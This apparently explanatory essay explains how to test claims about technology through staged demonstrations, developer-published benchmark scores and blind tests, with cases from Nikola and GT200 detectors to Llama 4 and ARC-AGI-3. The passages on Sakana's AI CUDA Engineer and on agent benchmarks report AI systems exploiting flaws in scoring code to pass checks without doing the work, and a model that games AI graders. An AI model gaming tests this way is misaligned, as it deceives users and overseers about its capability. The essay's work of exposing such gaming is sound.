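Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, gave a different account under oath in July 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said the video showed abilities the system did not have, such as stopping at a red light and starting again on green, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2023). The car was following a route Tesla had chosen and mapped beforehand. Drivers took control during test runs, and one car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself.

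Elluswamy testified that the video's intent was to show what was possible, "not to accurately portray what was available for customers in 2016" (Newser, *Engineer Says Tesla Self-Driving Video Was Staged*, 2023). Musk had reportedly told staff much the same about the video's message. But The Drive points out that the caption was in the present tense, and a customer could not have guessed from it that Tesla was describing a goal.

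The car may well have driven that route without help in the published take. Mapping a route in advance is a legitimate engineering method, and some robotaxis depend on detailed maps. But success on a prepared route is weak evidence that the car could drive another, and nobody outside Tesla could tell how much preparation had gone into this one. A passenger who named a different destination on the morning of filming would have found out whether the car could manage without that preparation. Testing the system on both the prepared task and a changed one is even better, because the drop in performance between them roughly measures how much the preparation mattered.

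In January 2018 Nikola, an American start-up developing electric and hydrogen trucks, posted a video of its prototype, the Nikola One, apparently driving along a level road. The truck could not drive. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment of the company's founder, Trevor Milton, a crew had towed the truck to the top of a hill, released the brakes and let it roll down three times. They had removed the batteries for safety and taped up a door to keep it from falling off.

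Hindenburg Research, a firm that investigates companies and bets against their shares, exposed the trick in September 2020, days after General Motors announced a $2 billion deal with Nikola. Engadget's *The SEC is reportedly looking into Nikola's electric truck promises* (2020) reproduces the firm's statement that it had investigated the site and had text messages from a former employee. According to Thalen's report for the Daily Dot, Nikola replied that it had never described the truck as driving under its own propulsion, only as "in motion". That was true of the caption, but Milton had told an audience in 2016 that the truck "fully functions and works". Asking him to drive it back up the hill would have been enough to test that claim.

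Nikola paid $125 million to settle a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, according to Hetzner's *EV truckmaker Nikola pays $125 million to settle SEC investor fraud case* (2021). A jury convicted Milton of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison in December 2023. President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Nikola CEO Says Trump Pardon Protects $70 Million Claim* (2025).

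### Hidden resources

The Nikola One had already appeared on stage in December 2016. The US Department of Justice alleges that it had no gears or motors and that staff towed it into place the night before. A power cord from the wall ran under the truck to supply its lights and screens, and somebody had to disconnect it by hand as the stage turned. Staff switched the headlights on by remote control, and the dashboard displays were tablets showing pictures of a dashboard. An air line kept the brakes and suspension working because the truck's own air supply had a slow leak.

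Here the machine was real, but it depended on things that the audience could not see. Jan Sloot's box, with its hidden hard disk, was similar. AI systems offer more ways to hide outside help, because a thin cable or a wireless connection can provide large amounts of remote computing power, stored answers or a search engine. A company might demonstrate a model that supposedly runs on a phone while the phone sends every question to a data centre.

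The tester should ask for a list of everything the system needs and then take away everything else. A model that runs on a phone should still work in flight mode, in a room without coverage, on a phone the tester bought that morning. If the tester can't remove a resource, they can often measure it. For example, a company that says its system costs a cent per task should let the tester record how many processors the system uses during the demonstration, and for how long.

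Inspection has to take place during the performance. Maelzel's audience saw every part of the cabinet, but never all of it at once and never during a game. Inspecting a machine only before a demonstration leaves the same opportunity for trickery.

### Why XPeng cut its robot open

People sometimes think a real machine is fake. On 5 November 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng presented a humanoid robot called IRON, which walked across a stage so smoothly that many viewers thought somebody was inside. According to KrASIA's *Was there a person inside Xpeng’s robot?*, some believed they could see the outline of an ear, or of underwear beneath the back covering. They had some reason for suspicion, because Tesla had introduced its own robot project in 2021 with a performer in a bodysuit, according to Notebookcheck's *XPeng engineers cut open humanoid robot Iron*.

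The next day XPeng switched the robot on in front of an audience and cut through the covering of one leg with scissors to expose the machinery. IRON then walked across the stage again, according to New Atlas' *Insanely lifelike robot cut open to prove it's not a human* (2025). Chief executive He Xiaopeng said the company had decided to do this only an hour beforehand, and City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot* reports that XPeng's shares rose by nearly 9%.

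The cut was strong evidence that XPeng's robot had no person inside, because an ordinary performer in a suit would have had a leg where the scissors went in. A company faking the robot would have injured the performer and ruined its reputation, while XPeng only damaged a piece of artificial skin.

Economists call an action of this kind a costly signal. It is good evidence only if it costs a company with a fake product much more than a company with a genuine one. Nikola's launch was a large, filmed event, but a company with a working truck would have paid about the same for it, so the expense showed little about whether Nikola's truck worked.

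Some people still had doubts, and Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* notes a theory that the performer had a prosthetic leg. This is possible, and it is the right sort of objection because it names a fake that would pass the test. But XPeng would have had to find an amputee who could walk like a model on a leg that looked like a robot's. If one faker in fifty could have arranged that, what the cut showed is still about 50 times as likely with a real robot as with a fake. Opening the robot elsewhere on its body removes most of the remaining doubt, and XPeng also unzipped the panel on its back in a video.

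The cut was good evidence that nobody was inside IRON, but it did not show that the robot could act on its own. A remote operator could have been guiding it, or it could have been repeating a programmed walk, and cutting open the leg would not have revealed either. Evidence of the robot's usefulness will have to come from its work. XPeng plans to use it first for guided tours and similar jobs in its own sales centres and premises, and to start delivering it to customers in 2027.

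An accidental fall provided further evidence. *China’s Xpeng humanoid robot faceplants during public debut* (Ngo, 2026) reports that on 31 January 2026 IRON walked to the centre of a stage in a Shenzhen shopping mall, raised an arm and fell on its face. It couldn't get up, and staff carried it away. XPeng's vice-president said the fall had eased the suspicion that a human performer was operating the robot (TechNode, 2026). This claim serves XPeng's interests but is reasonable, since most people put out their hands when they fall. The fall is weaker evidence than the cut, because a performer could fall on purpose.

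### What a live demonstration can show

A live demonstration in which visitors choose the tasks prevents several of these tricks. The company can't cut delays, edit prompts or discard bad takes, and it can prepare only for tasks it expects. The demonstration is good evidence that the system can do such tasks at least sometimes. Visitors also see things that a promotional video leaves out, such as how long they have to wait, how carefully they have to phrase a request, and whether the system detects its own mistakes.

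A staged demonstration can't show much about reliability, because a visit allows only a few tries. If a system completes all five tasks that visitors give it, its true success rate could still be as low as 55%, since a system with that rate would complete all five about one time in twenty. A demonstration also doesn't show what resources the system uses unless somebody measures them. Nor does handling unexpected tasks rule out a hidden human operator, who could improvise the responses over a wireless link.

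Who chooses the tasks matters more than whether the event is live. Maelzel's exhibitions and IRON's choreographed walk through the mall were both live. A visitor can bring a task in a sealed envelope, or ask for the last task again with one detail changed. If the company insists on its own examples, the event is not much better evidence than a film.

A public failure should be interpreted as carefully as a success. In February 2026 Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* reported several accidents at Chinese robot shows, and internet users concluded that companies were showing their machines too early. XPeng answered that its robot IRON had already walked normally several times that day. Both can be right, because one fall is weak evidence against the claim that a robot can walk, but stronger evidence against the claim that it is ready to work in a crowd. A robot that succeeds 99% of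 the time has about a 5% chance of failing at least once in five performances, compared with about 83% for a robot that succeeds 70% of the time. Seeing at least one failure in five performances therefore favours the lower success rate by about 17 to 1.

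## Test scores published by the developer

A benchmark score counts failures as well as successes, so it avoids the main weakness of a staged demonstration. Developers publish dozens of scores with each new model, and most probably record accurately what happened in the test. But a score also depends on which questions the test contains, what software surrounds the model, how many attempts the developer allows and how the scoring code marks answers. Any of these can raise a score without anybody lying, sometimes without the developer noticing.

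### Luck in small tests

If a model answers *n* independent questions and gets a share *p* of them right, luck typically moves the score by about one standard error:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that developers often use as a benchmark, has 30 questions a year across its two papers. A model that gets 24 right scores 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30), or 7.3 percentage points. Its true success rate on questions of this kind could easily be anywhere from about 65% to 95% (two standard errors either side). If a rival gets 21 right, or 70%, its standard error is 8.4 points, and the standard error of the gap between the two scores is √(7.3² + 8.4²), or about 11 points. A ten-point lead is therefore very weak evidence that the first model is better.

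Most language models also choose their words partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that scores on AIME questions typically varied by 5 to 15 points when researchers changed only the random seed, the number that determines those choices. Developers can average out this variation by running every question many times. But repeated runs don't reduce the error that comes from which 30 questions the examiners chose, and halving that error takes four times as many questions.

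### Questions the model has seen

Contamination raises scores because a model can repeat an answer from its training data instead of solving the problem. It often happens by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the solutions. Developers can search the training data for exact copies of the questions and delete them, but that search can miss translated or reworded questions.

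A better check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Several families of models scored up to about 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. OpenAI used the same idea when it rebuilt ExploitBench from recent software flaws.

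Testers can also withhold information that a model should need to answer the questions. On one standard set of questions about X-rays, models that weren't given the images have outscored people. Those models must have used clues in the wording or remembered the answers, so a high score on that test is weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

Keeping the questions secret is the usual way to prevent contamination. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, publishes practice puzzles but reports top scores only on unpublished ones (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The foundation calls some of the unpublished puzzles "semi-private" because testing a commercial model means sending them to the company's servers. The company could in principle save them, so the protection depends partly on trust.

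### Choosing the best result

Suppose a model solves each question 40% of the time. If the developer lets it try five times and counts a question as solved when any try succeeds, the score is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. A customer who doesn't know the answers can't tell which of the five tries to use. Scoring the model's most common answer is fairer, because a customer could use that answer too. That score is for a system that costs five times as much per question.

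Developers also use benchmark scores to choose among versions of a model. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from the RLHF Book, lists decisions that developers base on these scores, including what data to train on and which version to release. This is sensible engineering, but the published score usually belongs to the version that did best in many unpublished comparisons, and such a score tends to reflect luck as well as ability.

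When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score earned by a different version of the model from the one people could download. The score came from Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, a public leaderboard that rates models by users' votes. Users write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models side by side and choose the more helpful one, according to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Meta advertised a second-place rating for Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, but acknowledged in small print that the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. The downloadable version wrote plainer answers and came 32nd when the leaderboard's operators tested it a few days later.

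The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. Later that month *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before the release. A few developers could do this, publish their best score and withdraw the others. If all 27 variants had been equally good, luck would still have put the top scorer about two standard errors above its true rating. The study also found that some developers received much more of the leaderboard's data than others. In one case, training on a limited amount of this data more than doubled a model's score on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar prompts.

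The operators replied that any developer could test unreleased models, that a lucky rating fades as people keep voting after the release, and that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Cohere also had an interest in the dispute, since its own models compete on the leaderboard. The point about luck is sound if the developer releases the variant that won, but it doesn't apply to Llama 4, because more votes for the experimental version would not have measured how good the downloadable one was.

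### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI previewed its o3 model in December 2024 with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had passed 2%. When the company released o3 the following April, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. The announced score apparently came from 180 problems and Epoch AI's from 290, which gives standard errors of about 3.2 and 1.8 points. The 15-point gap is about four times its standard error, so luck is a poor explanation for it.

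There were several innocent explanations. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness (the software around the model during a test), allowed more computing per question or used a different set of problems. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version, said the released o3 was a different model, and an OpenAI employee said the company had optimised it for speed and everyday use. OpenAI had said at the preview that the 25% score required a very large amount of computing, and its chart included a lower score close to Epoch AI's.

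Some people suspected cheating because OpenAI had access to many of the problems. But if the company had trained o3 on those problems, the released version would probably have done well on them too. The 25% was most likely a true score for a system that nobody could buy. It was good evidence of what OpenAI could build with a large computing budget, but the released version scored lower.

### Flaws in the scoring code

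In February 2025 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on Nvidia's chips. Sakana said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard ones. Within about a day, outsiders who ran the published code found that one kernel, reported as 150 times faster than the standard version, was about three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory flaw in the scoring code that let some kernels avoid the check for correct results.

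Such flaws can arise easily. The scoring code runs the standard program to get the right answer, then runs the new program and compares the two results. If the computer gives the new program the same piece of memory without wiping it, the right answer is already there. A program that does nothing will then pass the check and finish extremely fast.

Sakana's method made such a flaw much more damaging. The system wrote many kernels, kept the fastest and tried to improve on them. Even if only one kernel in a thousand exploits a flaw, a search for the highest score is likely to find that kernel and build on it.

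Estimating how much computation a task needs can expose such errors without anyone reading the code. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion operations by the usual method. A chip that does 60 trillion operations a second needs at least 2.3 milliseconds to do that. If the scoring code reports 0.02 milliseconds, the program has almost certainly skipped the multiplication.

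Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, are especially prone to scoring flaws because the scoring code often has to check the state of a whole computer system. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted some empty responses as successes. In some of its tasks the customer asks for something the rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent can achieve by doing nothing. By 2026 researchers had shown how to score 100% on several major benchmarks without solving a single task, usually by exploiting simple weaknesses in the test software.

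The models on those leaderboards didn't necessarily cheat, but a capable model under pressure to score well may find the same weaknesses by itself, so somebody should read a sample of what it did. AI judges can have weaknesses too. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

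### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B and called it the world's top open-source model. He had adapted it from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B using training data from the company Glaive, according to VentureBeat's *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model in the world*. Its special feature was checking its own reasoning before answering.

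Outsiders could not reproduce the scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that Reflection did worse than the Llama model it was built on, as The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports. Shumer said that the upload had gone wrong and that the public files were a mixture of different models. He then gave selected people access to a version on a private server. Artificial Analysis got better results from that version but could not confirm which model it was testing.

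Some users thought it was Anthropic's Claude. In a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, opened by gileneo under the title *Report*, one commenter listed the evidence, which included answers that seemed to identify the model as Claude and the way it divided text into tokens. The answers were weak evidence, because a model trained on text written by Claude may call itself Claude. The tokens were better evidence, because Llama and Claude divide text differently, and training Llama on Claude's writing would not change that. If a tester limits a reply to ten tokens, the two models stop at different places.

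VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) describes an investigation that Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published a month later. Chaudhary denied that the private server had used Claude, though he could reproduce some of the strange behaviour. He blamed the inflated scores on a bug in how the scoring code handled responses from an outside service, and released the model, its training data and the code so that others could check. The table compares his corrected scores with the announced scores and with Meta's published scores for the original Llama model.

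| Test | Announced | Corrected | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.9% | 86.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% | 46.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91.0% | 89.0% | 80.5% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 99.2% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1% | 87.6% | 87.5% |

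HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the change there amounts to about three problems and could easily be luck. The mathematics scores changed much more. Reflection's error rate on GSM8K rose sixfold, and almost all of its apparent lead over Llama on that test disappeared. The 99.2% should have raised suspicion from the start, because researchers believed that more than 1% of the answers in GSM8K's key were wrong, and a model that solved those questions correctly would be marked wrong.

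The corrected scores still show gains on four of the six tests, though Meta may have run its tests differently. The corrected scores also came from one of the people whose work was in question. A Reddit user pointed out that Chaudhary had a month in which he could have trained a new model to fit his explanation. Nobody outside Glaive can now determine what ran on the private server in September. The files Chaudhary released at least gave outsiders a fixed model to test, which they should have had on the first day.

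### Prothean Systems

Sometimes a reader can refute a claim by spending a few minutes with the benchmark's documentation. A start-up called Prothean Systems said that its technology had solved all 400 tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize, in 0.887 seconds. Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer who tests databases and writes under the name Aphyr, pointed out that ARC-AGI-2 has 120 public evaluation tasks and 1,000 training tasks, not 400 tasks to solve, although Prothean said there was no training data. Prothean also told researchers to download the 400 tasks from a web address that did not exist.

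The address pointed to the older ARC-AGI-1, which does have 400 public evaluation tasks, with their answers. Prothean may have confused the two versions. That would explain the number but not support the claim, because a program that has the answers can easily "solve" 400 puzzles in under a second.

Prothean had not published the code it said others should use to verify the result, so Kingsbury examined its public demonstration instead. The company said the demonstration ran without servers, but typing in a question triggered two requests to Wikipedia and ten messages to an online database. A feature that supposedly found links in meaning between two concepts counted their letters and chose words from a fixed list, so "cat" and "dog" would get the same links as "tea" and "war".

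Kingsbury also found a small impossibility in the company's white paper. Its formula for the depth of a data structure gives a tree with six nodes a height of eight, which would require at least nine nodes. Errors like this don't directly refute a test score, but they make the rest of the document less credible, since its writers evidently hadn't checked it. Kingsbury suspected that a chatbot had written much of the material and that its makers might sincerely believe it.

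### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's newer test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into small grid-based games without explaining the rules or the goal. The score compares how many actions the model takes on each level with how many a typical successful human player took. To score 100%, a model must finish every level at least as efficiently as those players. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

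In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. It scored 70.3% with a different harness, and ARC Prize verified both results. The scores differ largely because the harnesses handle memory differently. A language model retains nothing between requests unless the harness sends it back. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model keep whatever notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses the company's own method of condensing long conversations.

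OpenAI had complained in July that the test put its models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation grew too long, so the model repeatedly had to work out each game afresh. With both problems fixed, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

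Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores are legitimate, but they are useful for different purposes. The 100% is the better guide for someone who will use the model through OpenAI's products, which keep its reasoning and condense long conversations in the same way. The adapter gives no hints about the games, so using it isn't cheating. The 70.3% is better for comparing models from different companies, since every model gets the same help. It also shows how well a model performs when it must decide for itself what to write down.

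The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. The table uses figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and from ARC Prize.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (presumably) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and trails it slightly with the adapter. Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. Fable presumably got that score with the adapter, since its score with the standard harness is much lower.

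Comparing scores across the two columns is a mistake. The opening summary of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gave the 99.9% without mentioning a harness, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with that harness in July. The improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% was already huge, so OpenAI didn't need the unfair comparison with 99.9%.

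ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapter, scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the headline figure was the highest. With the standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Neither headline figure is the model's usual score, but the adapter's is much closer to it.

A harness built for one test can do far more than preserve memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official test. The team reran any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the higher score, so some of the gain may be luck. The team also developed the harness for games that anyone can study.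 ARC Prize has not verified the result. The score is good evidence that the software around a model can greatly raise its score, but weaker evidence of how the system would do on games the team had not seen.

### What a published score should state

A developer could prevent most of these misunderstandings in one short paragraph. For an imaginary model, it might read:

> The version of Model X on sale since 3 March scored 71% (standard error 2 points) on 500 unpublished questions that we have never held. It attempted each question once, using the test organiser's standard harness and no tools. The run used 10 million tokens and cost $100. We tested four other versions, which scored between 62% and 69%. The organiser has kept every answer, and the scoring code is public.

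A buyer most needs the exact version and the cost, to tell whether the tested system is the one on sale and whether using it that way is affordable. Someone comparing companies should first check that the harness and the number of attempts were the same for each model. If they differ, even a large lead may not show which model is better. If somebody finds a bug in the scoring code, a reviewer can mark the saved answers again without rerunning a model that the company may have withdrawn.

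A developer that ran the test should have recorded nearly all of these details. It may have good reasons to keep the questions secret, but it can hardly have a good reason to hide how many attempts it allowed. If it won't say, a reader should assume the score is the best the developer could get and expect the product to do worse.

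## Blind tests run by outsiders

A developer that runs its own test chooses the questions, the number of attempts and which results to publish. An outside tester can take over those choices, and a blind test also stops the system's operators from supplying the answers, intentionally or not. Fake bomb detectors show why testers need both precautions. Police officers and soldiers in several countries used them for years, and many sincerely believed the devices worked.

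### Fake bomb detectors

In 1993 the Quadro Corporation of South Carolina began selling the Quadro Tracker, a plastic handle with a swinging antenna, to American police departments and schools. A card in the device supposedly carried the "signature" of drugs, explosives or anything else the user wanted to find. The company sold about 1,000 of them, for up to $8,000 each, before the FBI obtained a ban in 1996. A jury acquitted three of the company's executives of fraud.

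British companies sold similar devices abroad. Iraq reportedly spent £52 million on the ADE 651, and Mexico bought more than 940 GT200s. Thai agencies bought 1,398 GT200s for more than 1.13 billion baht (roughly $35 million), according to The Nation's *NSTDA explains its THB7.57m test fee for bogus GT-200 bomb detectors*. The GT200 was supposed to detect explosives hundreds of metres away, powered only by the user's static electricity. British army engineers demonstrated it at arms fairs, which must have made it look respectable.

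Thai PBS World's *GT200* reports that the sellers told users not to open the device because they might damage the technology inside. When the BBC took one apart in 2010, it found no electronics, and the "sensor card" was a sheet of paper between two pieces of card. British courts later jailed the makers of the ADE 651 for ten years and of the GT200 for seven.

Many users believed in the GT200 because they had tried it themselves. Isra News' *In praise of GT200 bomb detector* describes a Thai sergeant who checked his device before each day's work by asking a colleague to hide a bomb in the camp, and was satisfied when the antenna pointed to it. But a slight tilt of the hand swings a loose antenna, so a user who guesses where the bomb is can steer the antenna without noticing. The colleague could also have revealed the location with a glance. When the device failed, the sergeant blamed lack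 of sleep or food, so no result could count against the device.

Experience in the field was just as misleading. Thai officers reported finding explosives, weapons or drugs in 173 of 236 incidents. Soldiers probably used the device mostly where they already suspected something, and they would have found some of these items without it. Successes are also easier to count than bombs that patrols miss. In October 2009, security forces in the Thai town of Su-ngai Kolok scanned a car with a GT200 and declared it safe. The car then exploded, killing one person and injuring 20.

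### The tests in Thailand and Mexico

In early 2010 Thailand's prime minister, Abhisit Vejjajiva, ordered a double-blind test. The testers hid 20 grams of explosive in one of four identical plastic boxes, and neither the operators nor the people with them knew which one. Reuters' *Government halts purchase of British-made bomb detector* (2010) reports Abhisit's announcement that the operators had chosen the right box in only 4 of 20 attempts. Guessing would be right five times on average. A detector that found the right box half the time would get four or fewer right in only 0.6% of such tests.

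The testers reached this result without looking inside the GT200, because confidentiality agreements prevented it. Abhisit stopped further purchases, but security officials kept using the devices they had, according to the Bangkok Post's *Government bombs out*.

A Mexican test the following year compared the device's performance with and without blinding. A judge in a drug case ordered the test, and two physicists, Mochán and Ramírez-Solís, ran it in an abandoned ballroom and described it in *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector* (2013). The sample was more than 1,600 pills and four bullets, which soldiers had supposedly detected with a GT200 from outside the defendant's house. Before the test began, the two army operators signed a statement that the room, the boxes and the sample were suitable.

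In an open round, everybody watched one soldier put the sample in one of eight boxes, and the other soldier then searched for it. The GT200 pointed to the right box in all four attempts. For the blind round, the participants split into two teams, each with a soldier and a physicist. One team tossed a coin three times to choose a box, hid the sample and left before the other came in to search, so nobody in the room during a search knew which box held the sample. The GT200 was right in 3 of 20 attempts, where guessing gives 2.5 on average. That result is about 200 times as likely from a useless device as from one that works half the time.

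The operators explained that they were tired, that the stairs had left them out of breath, that an envelope had smelled of marijuana, and that the manual recommended using a dog as well. One suggested that the device was picking boxes next to the right one, but the manual gave its accuracy as two metres and the boxes were about six metres apart. The open round had already answered most of these objections, because the device "worked" in the same room with the same boxes when the operator knew where to point it.

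The test had one flaw. The soldiers swapped roles after every five searches, so they learned the results up to that point. This could have affected their confidence, but it couldn't have helped them predict where the next coin tosses would put the sample.

### How to design a blind test

Suppose a company says its software can tell from a phone recording whether an engine has a worn bearing. The company and the tester should first write down the claim, including the types of engine, the recording conditions and the accuracy. They should also agree on a pass mark, such as 16 correct answers out of 20, and the company should confirm that the conditions are fair.

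The tester then finds engines that the company has never recorded. For each one, a mechanic tosses a coin to decide whether to fit a worn bearing or a good one, and keeps the answers sealed. Somebody else makes the recordings, and the company's operator receives only numbered files. The software runs on a computer with no network connection, so it can't send the files to an engineer or another company's model. The operator may reject a recording as too noisy only before anyone opens the answers, and all other attempts count.

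A program that tosses a coin could pass by luck, but it rarely would. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. The number with 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 right is:

4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 6,196

The chance of passing by guessing is 6,196 ÷ 1,048,576, or about 0.6%. Software that is right 90% of the time passes about 96% of the time, so a pass favours the company's claim over guessing by a likelihood ratio of about 160. Software that is right 70% of the time passes only 24% of the time. Failing is therefore strong evidence against the company's claim of 90% accuracy, but weaker evidence that the software is useless.

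These figures assume that the company takes the test once. As with repeated takes of a video, enough tries will produce a lucky pass, so the report must include abandoned and repeated tests.

High reliability takes far more attempts to establish. If software succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of *n* successes in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. A tester therefore needs about 300 successes without a failure to say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 99%. With one failure, the tester needs 473 attempts in total. A perfect score on 20 tasks supports a rate of only about 86%. Some claims are of 99.9% reliability, which would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure to establish.

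Tests of AI often need another kind of blinding because people have to judge the answers. If a company says its model writes better legal summaries than a rival's, the judges should receive the summaries unlabelled, in random order and in the same format. Including some summaries written by lawyers gives the scores a reference point.

Isolating the system can also be harder. A company may refuse to give the tester its model for fear of theft. It could then bring its own computer to a locked room, disconnect it from all networks and load the tasks from a memory stick. If the product needs the web, the tester can record its traffic and block every site that isn't on an agreed list. If the company only offers access through its own servers, the tester has to use each question only once and treat it as public afterwards.

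### Workado's 98%

A carefully run test can still use the wrong tasks. From November 2022 to June 2024, Workado, an Arizona company, advertised software for detecting AI-written text, and by October 2023 it was claiming 98.3% accuracy. The US Federal Trade Commission traced the origin of that figure and alleged in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, that the company had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted.

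Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, then tested it on texts not used in training. The 98.3% was measured on academic writing, but Workado promoted the software mainly for marketing copy and other everyday text. The students had also published results for non-academic writing, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

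When the FTC announced the case, it said that accuracy on general text was just 53% and that the product "did no better than a coin toss." That is slightly unfair, because 53.2% was the share of AI-written texts that the model detected. If the 74.5% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model also classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Workado's claim was still false, and a customer using the product to detect AI-written marketing copy would have missed nearly half of it.

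A customer could have discovered the problem in an afternoon by testing the software on 40 pieces of marketing copy, half written before ChatGPT's release and half newly generated by a chatbot. Software with 98.3% accuracy would make at most three mistakes more than 99% of the time, while software with 74.5% accuracy would make about ten on average.

The FTC approved a final order in 2025 that forbids Workado to advertise the accuracy of its detectors without reliable evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) explains that the evidence must also be timely. This is sensible for AI detectors because each new chatbot may write differently. Workado said its software could recognise text from Claude and Bard, but the students had trained the model only on text from ChatGPT.

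### Testing the advertised mechanism

Outsiders can test a claim about how a system works by replacing the advertised part and seeing whether performance falls. In June 2025 Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which is said to imitate the brain. One part of the model plans slowly and another works out details quickly. It has only 27 million parameters, and Sapient said it had scored 41% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after training on about 1,000 tasks. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports what the ARC Prize foundation found when it examined the model.

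ARC Prize first ran the system on 100 hidden tasks, where it scored 32%, nine points lower than on the public tasks. The drop is less than twice its standard error, so it could be mostly luck, and the hidden tasks may also have been a little harder. A model overfitted to the public tasks might have scored 10% or less. ARC Prize therefore accepted that the system was impressive for its size, though it scored only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

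The foundation then replaced the brain-inspired part with an ordinary transformer of the same size, leaving everything else unchanged. The score came within about five points of the original, even though nobody had tuned the replacement. Most of the benefit came from features that Sapient had emphasised much less, such as an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back to it for improvement. A single round of improvement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it.

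Sapient had also trained the system on the worked examples from each of the 400 evaluation tasks, though not on the test answers. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, it still scored 31%. Most of its ability therefore came from practising the puzzles in the test, and in its published form it can't attempt a puzzle it wasn't trained on.

ARC Prize largely confirmed the claimed performance but found that the two-speed design was mostly not the reason for it. An investor who licensed that design would have paid for the wrong part. ARC Prize could discover this because Sapient had published its code and the main scoring run cost only $148.50.

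### Whether the model tested is the model sold

A company can pass a test with one model and sell another, or quietly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one later. Services that resell other companies' models may be tempted to do the same. If the model's files are public, a tester can use them to generate reference answers and compare these with the answers customers receive.

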